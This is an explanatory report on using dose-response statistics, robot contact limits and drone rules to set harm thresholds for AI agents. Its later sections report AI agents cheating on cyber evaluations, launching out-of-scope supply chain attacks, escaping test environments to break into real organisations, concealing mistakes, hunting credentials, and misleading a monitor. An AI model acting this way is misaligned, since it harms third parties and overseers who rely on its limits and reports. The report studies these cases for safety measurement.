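| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 7 | 4.7 | 6.6 |

The NOAEL for this study is four hours, although two of the 20 four-hour runs caused harm. If run length made no difference, both harmful runs would fall among the four-hour runs rather than the controls about 24% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. If the company had done 200 runs of each kind with the same rates of harm, the difference would have been highly significant and the NOAEL would have dropped to two hours.

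The two curves give similar benchmark doses for 10% risk, but very different ones for smaller risks:

| Chosen risk of harm per run | Time between checks, constant hazard | Time between checks, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 1% | 0.3 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 2 minutes | 24 minutes |

The gap widens because the curves have different shapes near zero. Reducing risk tenfold requires cutting time roughly tenfold if hazard is constant, but only about threefold if hazard rises, since risk then depends on the square of the time. The company observed rates of 10% and 35%, so its data largely determine the answer for 10%, while the answer for 1% depends mostly on which curve it assumes. The same uncertainty applies to any damage onset defined by a low rate of harm.

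Statistical tests don't settle the choice between the two curves. Both pass a standard test of fit at the level EPA recommends. EPA's preferred measure for comparing curves, the Akaike information criterion, favours rising hazard by about four points. That is a moderate lead, but it would have shrunk to less than one point if a single one-hour run had caused harm. It would be better to collect more data where the curves differ. In 200 one-hour runs, the company should expect about seven harmful ones if the hazard is constant and about one if it rises.

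The same effect appears in real data, though it is weaker when harm increases steeply with dose. EPA describes an analysis of studies in which animals inhaled lethal chemicals. On average, the NOAEL was 1.6 times the lower limit on the dose for 1% extra deaths with one type of curve, and 3.6 times that limit with another. The choice of curve therefore changed the limit by a factor of a little over two, compared with more than four in the invented example.

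More and colleagues recommend averaging over a set of curves, giving more weight to those the data support. The resulting interval reflects the disagreement between the curves, which would be lost by choosing only one. However, averaging cannot make up for missing observations at low doses, and it accounts only for the curves in the set.

### Uncertainty factors

A benchmark dose applies to the animals and conditions in the study. To set a limit for people, regulators divide the benchmark dose's lower confidence limit by uncertainty factors. *Benchmark Dose Modeling Introduction*, by Davis and Gift, lists five that EPA uses in its program for assessing chemicals. They allow for differences between species, differences between people, the lack of a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the use of short studies to predict the effects of long exposure, and gaps in the data. Each factor is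 10, 3 or 1.

In the invented example, the one-sided 95% lower limits on the time for 10% risk are about 1.9 hours with constant hazard and 3.2 hours with rising hazard. The company might divide these limits by 10 because a test server differs from a customer's live systems, and by 3 because customers differ from one another. The limits would then be about four minutes with constant hazard or six minutes with rising hazard. The combined factor of 30 affects the result far more than the choice of curve.

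Experts choose the size of these factors, so even a limit that starts from observed harm depends partly on their judgement. Its advantage is that outsiders can see which part was measured and which was judged. Measurements can also replace the factors. For example, if the company compared test runs with live runs and found only twice as much harm in live use, it could justify a factor smaller than 10.

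Some toxicologists have suggested that the benchmark dose needs an additional factor, because by definition it causes some harm, whereas the NOAEL supposedly causes none. More and colleagues apply the same factors to both. This seems right, since the NOAEL also allows some harm but doesn't specify how much.

### Change points and true thresholds

Neither curve in the example contains a safe period. Both give a small risk for even a minute without checks. Change-point regression instead allows for a level of exposure below which harm doesn't rise at all. A simple version is:

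P(d) = P(0) when d is at or below τ

P(d) = P(0) + β(d − τ) when d is above τ

Risk rises at rate β beyond the change point τ. An analyst tries many values of τ, finds the best β for each, and keeps the pair that makes the observed results most probable.

With the invented data, τ is 2.4 hours and β is 0.0625 per hour. The fitted line matches the data exactly, with no risk at one and two hours, 10% at four and 35% at eight. But an approximate 95% interval for the change point runs from 0.4 to 3.8 hours, so the exact fit isn't strong evidence that the agent is safe for 2.4 hours. The interval is also valid only if a change point exists, and the rising-hazard curve, which has none, fits the data well too.

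Scientists have argued over this problem for decades in the case of low-dose radiation. High doses clearly cause cancer, and the standard model for radiation protection assumes that the extra risk is proportional to the dose, however low the dose. One argument for this assumption is that a single mutation could in theory start a tumour, and the EPA makes the same argument for chemicals that cause cancer. Critics reply that cells repair damage and that the body may deal with small amounts of it completely. In 2005, the French academies of science and medicine questioned the use of the proportional model at low doses. A year later, a US National Research Council committee concluded that the model fit the evidence best.

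Larger studies are of limited help in detecting the effects of low radiation doses, because many people get cancer for other reasons and random variation in those cases hides a small effect. If risk is proportional to dose, detecting the effect of one-tenth of the dose takes about 100 times as many people. If 500 people are enough at a high dose, a study at one-hundredth of that dose would need about five million. In a study that large, small differences in smoking or medical care can also produce a detectable effect, so an observed effect may not come from the radiation.

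A regulator can set a limit without settling the dispute. For some carcinogens, EPA draws a straight line from the lower limit on the benchmark dose down to the background rate. In the invented example, a line from 10% risk at 1.9 hours gives 1% risk at about 11 minutes. If a true threshold exists, this limit is needlessly strict, but it errs on the side of safety.

A group's curve can also be smooth even when each member has a sharp threshold. Each person may feel no pain until a robot presses with a certain force, but that force differs from person to person, so the share of people in pain rises gradually as the force increases. Agents could behave the same way. One task might go wrong after an hour, when the agent loses track of an instruction, and another only after six hours.

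### Contact limits for collaborative robots

A collaborative robot works beside people without a safety fence, so it will sometimes hit or squeeze someone. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits the pressure and force of such contacts at 29 places on the body. The exposure is pressure or force, and the harm is the onset of pain. Pressure limits apply to contact with fairly sharp parts and force limits to contact with blunt ones.

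Some of the limits came from experiments at the University of Mainz funded by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). In DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a machine pressed a probe against 100 healthy volunteers with steadily increasing force until it began to hurt. At the chewing muscle, the median pain threshold was 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 kilograms, and the middle 80% of volunteers ranged from 9 to 26 newtons. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons and the middle 80% ranged from 35 to 102.

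Pain is a useful measure because volunteers can report it before they are hurt more seriously. Small studies of volunteers suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that causes pain. Even so, the Mainz researchers found 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements (1.3 per thousand), all in the second round or later. DGUV considers the pain thresholds safe limits for healthy people, but cautions against applying them directly to sick people.

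The limit for clamping by fairly sharp parts is the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, so three-quarters of people would feel some pain before a robot reached it. That proportion would be far too high for broken bones, but it may be reasonable for slight pain in a rare accident. The severity of the harm determined how much of it this limit allows.

Most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional because no complete set of verified values existed at the time. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report three studies meant to replace them, conducted at the Fraunhofer IFF institute in Germany. The studies used a hand-cranked probe for clamping and a pendulum for impacts at up to 1.25 metres per second. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense up in advance. After each painless impact, the experimenter released the pendulum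 from slightly higher, until the volunteer said "stop". The pain threshold for an impact therefore lies between the last painless impact and the painful one.

These studies tested assumptions behind earlier limits. ISO/TS 15066 generally allows twice as much pressure or force in a brief impact as in clamping. In the Fraunhofer experiments, the ratio varied with the part of the body, from 1.1 to 2.7 for blunt contact and from 1.4 to 5.6 for fairly sharp contact. Doubling the clamping limit therefore sets the impact limit too high for some parts of the body and too low for others.

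The measurements also varied between laboratories. Fraunhofer tested a control group of 11 people with the same kind of probe as the Mainz researchers. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average almost three times as high as Fraunhofer's, and nearly seven times as high at the abdominal muscle. Results from a separate experiment with 90 men were much closer to Fraunhofer's. The control group was small, but sampling error alone seems unlikely to explain such large differences. Even a limit fitted to direct measurements of harm may need a second laboratory to confirm it.

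The neck muscle was the most dangerous site the Fraunhofer researchers considered, and the only one they did not test on volunteers. The project's physicians judged the risk unacceptable because pressure there might affect nerves that control vital functions and could make someone lose consciousness and fall. The researchers instead set the neck limits by multiplying their limits for the temple by 1.2, because the Mainz study had found similar pain thresholds at the two sites.

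The limits are now in a full standard, ISO 10218. The Robot Report says the 2025 revision includes material from ISO/TS 15066, and IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, writes that part 2 contains pressure and force limits.

### Robot crash tests and head-injury criteria

Before these experiments, some robot designers borrowed a measure from car safety called the Head Injury Criterion. It combines how strongly the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

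HIC = maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × [average acceleration between t₁ and t₂]<sup>2.5</sup>

Acceleration is in multiples of gravity, and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end, in seconds, of the short interval that gives the highest value. Car-safety researchers had linked the criterion to serious head injuries, so it seemed a natural way to calculate how fast a robot could safely move.

Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center checked this in 2007 by driving robot arms into a crash-test dummy. At speeds up to two metres per second, the criterion stayed far below the levels associated with serious injury, even for heavy robots. Beyond a certain mass, making the robot heavier hardly changed the result, because the head moved away with it. Earlier calculations had predicted much more dangerous impacts.

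Robots with low scores could still be dangerous. A slow robot can break bones in the face or crush someone against a wall, and a criterion based on head acceleration doesn't detect either danger well. Haddadin and his colleagues later dropped differently shaped objects onto pig tissue, had the damage medically classified, and used the results to calculate safe speeds for a given mass and shape. The tests changed the definition of harm as well as the limit. An AI developer could make the same mistake by carefully measuring one kind of damage while its agents cause another.

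### US rules on drones over people

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide which small drones could fly over people. An advisory committee proposed in 2016 that the main categories should depend on the chance that an impact would cause a serious injury, with limits of 1% and 30%. The FAA's final rule, published in 2021, uses energy instead:

- Category 1 covers drones that weigh no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams).
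- Category 2 covers drones that would injure a person less severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, about as much as a one-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres.
- Category 3 raises that limit to 25 foot-pounds but restricts where and how the drone can fly over people.
- Category 4 covers drones with an airworthiness certificate.

Drones in the first three categories also can't have exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

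The comparison with a rigid object matters because drones bend and break when they hit someone. In 2017, ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, measured the difference by striking a crash-test dummy's head with a 2.7-pound DJI Phantom 3 drone and with wood and steel blocks of about the same weight, all at around 50 feet per second. From the dummy's sensors, the researchers estimated that the chance of serious head injury was at most 0.03% for the drone and at least 99% for the blocks. An older method for falling debris, which uses weight and speed but ignores flexibility, gave about a 98% chance of death for the same drone.

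A theoretical limit based only on energy would therefore have been far too strict for this drone. However, the estimated chance of a serious neck injury was 11–13%, so the drone was much less safe than the head results alone suggest. These percentages come from formulas that researchers developed for car crashes to convert a dummy's movements into probabilities. They are not counts of injured people, and they give little information about cuts or eye injuries.

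In 2019, ASSURE reported a further 512 impact tests and simulations, which covered 16 types of drones, objects and payloads and included tests on cadavers. But the energy limits in the rule are a compromise between injury data and ease of testing. A manufacturer can measure the energy its drone transfers much more easily than it can estimate an injury rate for people who might be underneath.

### Applying these methods to software agents

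An AI developer could use the statistical methods with few adjustments, and could count small unauthorised changes to files much as the robot engineers measured pain. But the pain limits are useful partly because researchers have some evidence of how much more force it takes to cause an injury than to cause pain. A developer would need similar evidence linking small unauthorised changes to large losses.

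Benchmark dose methods also assume that harm does not fall as exposure rises. This is plausible when exposure is measured as time without human checks, but less so when it is measured as capability. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes but be more useful to a criminal, so accidents could become rarer while deliberate attacks become more damaging. A single curve for total harm might then fall before it rises, so the developer would do better to fit separate curves for accidents and misuse.

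Twenty runs of an agent may also provide less information than twenty animals, because every run uses the same model and one flaw can cause the same failure in many of them. Toxicologists have a similar problem with fetuses from the same litter, which resemble one another more than fetuses from different litters. EPA considers it more rigorous to analyse the proportion of affected fetuses in each litter than to count only how many litters had any affected fetuses. For agents, the equivalent of a litter might be a group of runs on the same task. If 200 runs consist of 20 attempts at each of ten tasks, and outcomes within a task have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 runs provide about as much information as 42 independent runs.

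The greatest difference is that robots and drones don't change while engineers measure them. A steel probe that presses with 50 newtons in the laboratory presses with the same force in a factory. An agent can behave differently after its developer updates the model, a customer connects a new tool, or someone rewrites its instructions. It might also recognise a test and behave more carefully than it would in real use. Any of these could change the point at which damage begins, even if the number of hours between checks stays the same.

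The FAA's drone rule partly addresses the problem of updates by requiring manufacturers to tell operators which modifications leave a drone within its category. An AI developer could publish a similar list of changes that do not affect a measured limit, and repeat the tests after any other change. It would first have to show that the listed changes leave the limit valid, which is harder for changes to a language model than for changes to a propeller guard.

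## Controlled tests of AI agents

In a controlled test, researchers give several AI models the same task and count how often a chosen outcome occurs. They know the number of runs and can hold other conditions fixed, as toxicologists do with dose groups. The exposure variable is usually the model's capability, which tends to rise from one release to the next. The test may measure an ability, such as completing a simulated attack, or a propensity, meaning how often an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for.

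### The 32-step attack on a simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with weaknesses to attack. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and works alone. If it finishes every step, the run counts as a full-chain completion.

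No model released before 2026 completed the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first completion, in April 2026, when Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished it in six of ten.

The intervals in the table are 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true completion rates compatible with each count. The counts are for runs of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), except GPT-4o's, which are for 10 million.

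| Model | Release | Average steps out of 32 | Full-chain completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
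| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | April 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 3–56% or 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

Reports differ on how many times GPT-5.5 completed the attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and Anterola and colleagues give two completions, the figure from AISI's first evaluation, but AISI's later post gives three. The Kimi K3 result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed the attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

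A model's failure in every run is weaker evidence of inability than it appears. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.5 as failing in all 15 runs and put its success rate below 5%. But AISI let only five of the model's runs continue to 100 million tokens, and even 15 failures would be compatible with a success rate of 22%. The first successes also do not conclusively show that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint was more capable than Opus 4.6. If the two had been equally capable, all three completions in their 20 combined runs would have gone to Mythos Preview about 11% of the time, so a toxicologist using the no-observed-adverse-effect level would not have counted the difference as an effect.

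The average number of steps makes the change more convincing. A model that usually stops around step 11 is unlikely to be finishing half its attacks, even if the interval for five runs includes that rate. The newer checkpoint's six completions and the later models' results are also evidence that something changed in April.

### The first-completion trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards when a model's full-chain completion rate on this range is distinguishable from zero. They would fix the token budget at 100 million, keep the same test software and register the number of trials in advance. This threshold is the lowest of several proposed for cyber risk. Higher ones would cover finding software flaws autonomously and attacking well-defended networks unaided.

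They prefer the first completion as the threshold, rather than a percentage such as 5%, for three reasons. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first completion marks a real change in ability. A company would also find a first completion harder to dispute than a percentage, because someone would have to defend choosing 5% over 4% or 10%. They also say that OpenAI and AISI independently identified the models that first completed the attack as reaching a meaningful threshold.

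The conflicting reports on GPT-5.5 illustrate the second reason. Suppose a rule triggered safeguards only when the lower end of the interval exceeded 5%. Three completions in ten would trigger them (lower end 6.7%), but two would not (2.5%). Under the first-completion rule, either count would trigger them.

The rule requires the interval's lower end to be above zero, which is meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter, but one success in any number of trials is enough to satisfy it. The lower end is the true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were zero, no run could succeed, so one success always puts the lower end above zero. It is 0.25% after one success in ten trials and 0.0025% after one in a thousand.

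For a model with a true completion rate of p, the chance of triggering the rule is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| True completion rate | 10 trials | 20 trials | 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A model that completes the attack in 5% of runs would more often than not fail to trigger the rule if its developer registered ten trials, but would almost always trigger it with 60. A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards has a reason to register few trials, much as a chemical manufacturer had a reason to test few animals. A developer that must register the number before seeing the results can still choose a small one.

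A regulator could solve this by setting the number of trials itself. Cost is not much of an obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 60 runs would cost about $5,100. But choosing 60 trials means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of missing a 5% completion rate, so the number of trials still implies the kind of percentage that this approach was meant to avoid.

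The regulator could instead state the percentage openly and require the developer to show that the agent's completion rate is below it. For a threshold of 5%, the developer would need 59 runs without a completion, at one-sided 95% confidence. Ten such runs would not be enough, since they are compatible with a completion rate as high as 26%. As with the benchmark dose, a developer that wanted a favourable result would have to collect more data.

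If a rule depends on one success, someone also needs to check that the success was genuine. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. A model that completed a task by cheating could trigger the rule without having the ability the rule is meant to detect, although the cheating might itself be a reason for safeguards.

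### The effect of the token budget

A run that reaches its token limit counts as a failure even if the agent was still making progress. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget because a model that fails all ten runs at 100 million tokens might succeed with more. They cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens and say no plateau has appeared.

Later analysis by AISI staff found more mixed results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the average number of completed steps was still growing at the end of the token budget, and classed growth below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak. Three of five models were still improving faster than that at 100 million tokens, but Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had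 probably reached the limit of its ability after completing few steps, while Mythos Preview had completed most of them. A larger budget might therefore change the verdict on only some models.

A fixed token budget makes models comparable, but attackers can use more tokens. At the price AISI reports for Opus 4.6, a billion tokens would cost about $850, a small sum for a determined criminal. A model's failure at 100 million tokens is therefore not strong evidence that criminals couldn't succeed with it.

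The budget could also be used as an exposure variable. Developers release only a few models a year, and each may be far more capable than the last, but investigators can give one model 10, 20, 50 or 100 million tokens and see when it starts completing attacks. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting ability as a function of computation instead of as a single score. A regulator could use such a curve to find the budget at which a model completes, say, 10% of its attacks. A model that needs 20 million tokens to reach that rate would be a greater concern than one that needs 500 million, though both can complete attacks.

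### A harder range

The Last Ones has a planted route to success and few defences. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no planted route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

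Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished; a technical fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so the results provide little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside.

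Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. If AISI had stopped every run at 70 million, at least half of the 12 successes would have counted as failures.

Completions went from none with GPT-5.6 Sol to all with GPT-6 Astra, so the ability emerged somewhere between the two models, but the results do not show where or how the completion rate rose. Testing intermediate checkpoints might show this, if OpenAI kept them. AISI published the result about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a safeguard that depended on this range would have come too late for that model.

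### Unrequested harm in a simulation

The cyber ranges measure what agents can do when told to attack. In September 2026, AISI published a test of what they do without that instruction. AISI gave models a simulated security assignment with limits on what they were allowed to attack, and counted the runs in which they attacked the software supply chain outside those limits. A supply chain attack tampers with software to reach the people who use it.

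Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The runs took place in a simulation, so no live system was harmed. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks.

If GPT-5.5 sets the background rate, GPT-5.6 Sol is the first model to exceed it by at least one run in a hundred, and GPT-6 Astra is the first to exceed it by at least one in ten. Both results apply only to these instructions and this simulation. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites another AISI evaluation in which the model took malicious actions in up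 to 12% of runs when it was unclear whether the internet was in scope.

In other tests, the models rank in the opposite order. The same post describes OpenAI's simulated use of its coding agent Codex, in which behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to was about half as common with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI also credits Astra with respecting task boundaries. The conflicting findings could both be right, because a model may behave better on ordinary programming tasks and worse on security assignments. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

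The level of human oversight also affected the result. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks. The 29.2% rate therefore applies to an agent without effective human checks. AISI could repeat the test with a reviewer who answered every request, or every tenth one, to measure how the rate depends on oversight.

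AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that detects a simulation might act more carefully, or less carefully if it infers that nobody can be hurt, so the rate in real use could be higher or lower than in tests. The institute also warns that new kinds of failure are much harder to find than known kinds, which testers can look for using information from past incidents.

### A laboratory trial that found no effect

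An uplift trial measures how much AI helps people do something dangerous. Investigators randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI model and compare how many succeed. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial of 153 novices doing biological laboratory work. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the whole procedure (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

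The trial did not detect an onset of uplift, but with only nine successes in total, it could have missed a substantial one. A 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have made novices much less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. If access to AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, the rate would have to rise to about 22%, more than three times the original.

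Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want investigators to set in advance the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and to recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. When a trial finds no significant difference, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of that size.

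Their example of an effect that matters is a fivefold increase, and the trial by Hong and colleagues was large enough to show that one was very unlikely. But the possible biological threshold that Anterola and colleagues sketch would be reached at a doubling. Investigators would need more than 500 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling from a success rate of 6.6%. They would need fewer if they chose an easier procedure that more novices complete, but the result would be weaker evidence about the difficult work that limits real attackers.

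Human trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their result may not hold for the models available by the end of 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using completed trials to estimate how uplift depends on benchmark scores, then predicting uplift for new models from their scores. The result would resemble a dose–response curve, but a reliable curve would require many trials with models of different ability, and few good trials exist.

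### From test results to damage

A first completion in April 2026 does not mean that damage began then. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalise the agent for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. A real attacker would also need initial access to the network and a model without working safeguards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

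Damage can also begin before a model passes such a test. A criminal can use a weaker model to write fraudulent emails, and in the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues, most of the added losses come from simple crimes of this kind. Unrequested harm can come first too. AISI ran its September simulation after an earlier cyber test in which it found agents acting against real people and organisations.

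Tests with active defenders would narrow the gap between when an ability or propensity appears in testing and when damage begins. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, consider such tests necessary because agents have outgrown simpler settings, but warn that they are complex, expensive and dependent on the defenders' skill. If investigators added defences one at a time, they could find the level of protection at which a given model stops succeeding. Such a test would still show only when an ability or propensity appears under the conditions the investigators chose. To establish when damage begins, they would also need to know how often those conditions occur outside the laboratory and what agents do in them.

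## Harm that occurred while agents were being tested

In 2026, AI agents taking tests of their hacking ability broke into the systems of real organisations, which lost control of data and accounts. The break-ins were control incidents, meaning significant uninstructed actions by an agent that breach its task limits or human oversight. The developers also had records of harmless runs, so they could estimate how often harm occurred and compare that rate with the risk level they had assigned to each model.

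### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment isolated from the internet. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the models found a way out and attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents, counted each running copy of a model as one agent and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

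The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* notes that OpenAI considers this the most severe incident of its kind involving its models. It also describes six smaller incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, the earliest from the previous October. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites. None of the six was a break-in at another organisation, so counting all control incidents at OpenAI, rather than only break-ins, puts the start of the trouble months earlier.

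The total number of incidents may be much larger. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that its models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and a rate can't be calculated from them without the number of test runs. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

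### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cyber test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, the models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The agent was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the exercises, had noticed. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse that its released models have.

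The first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

| Model | Harmful runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It took credentials and user data from one company and deleted records. |
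| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database. |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | It broke into one company's application, then stopped. |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that there were no others. In a separate test, one of Anthropic's automated monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning that the model had written during its attack led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Claude could have made the same mistake when it reviewed the transcripts.

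Anthropic also revised its view of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were part of the exercise. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points within its attack and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until that evidence was unambiguous. The unreleased research model had stopped on its own in the original run but continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, though it attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

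Anthropic now thinks that two faults in the models contributed to the harm: biased reasoning about whether a target was real, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. This matters for setting a threshold because, if the model's behaviour contributed as well as the open connection, the risk will differ between models with the same access, and closing the connection may not solve the problem for all of them.

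### Rates of harm and their denominators

On August 4, AISI reported a similar problem in its own cyber tests. Of 122 runs, 10 included real-world actions that AISI had not authorized. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in this testing and again had no cyber safeguards.

A denominator is the number of runs, agents or hours over which harmful events were counted. The table shows how much denominators varied across the 2026 cases.

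| Case | Harmful | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents that joined the Hugging Face attack | about 700 | some 1,200 agents | about 58% |
| AISI runs with unsanctioned real-world actions | 10 | 122 runs | 8.2% |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 | 141,006 runs | 0.004% |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | about 481 million transcripts | 0.0000015% |

AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times the rate from Anthropic's first search, a gap too large for chance to explain. The 95% intervals, which treat each run as independent, are about 4% to 15% for AISI and 0.002% to 0.009% for Anthropic.

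Much of the gap between the two rates probably comes from internet access. AISI deliberately supplied a working connection, whereas Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained one. An agent in a sealed environment can't harm an outsider, so sealed runs add to the denominator without testing whether the agent would cause harm if it could. If only 73 of the 141,006 runs had both an open connection and a task that gave the agent a reason to use it, the six harmful runs would amount to 8.2%, the same rate as AISI's. Anthropic did not state in July how many of the runs had a live connection.

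Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions, a broader category. They also tested different models. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A test of Mythos 5 should therefore find more harm than a set of tests on several models.

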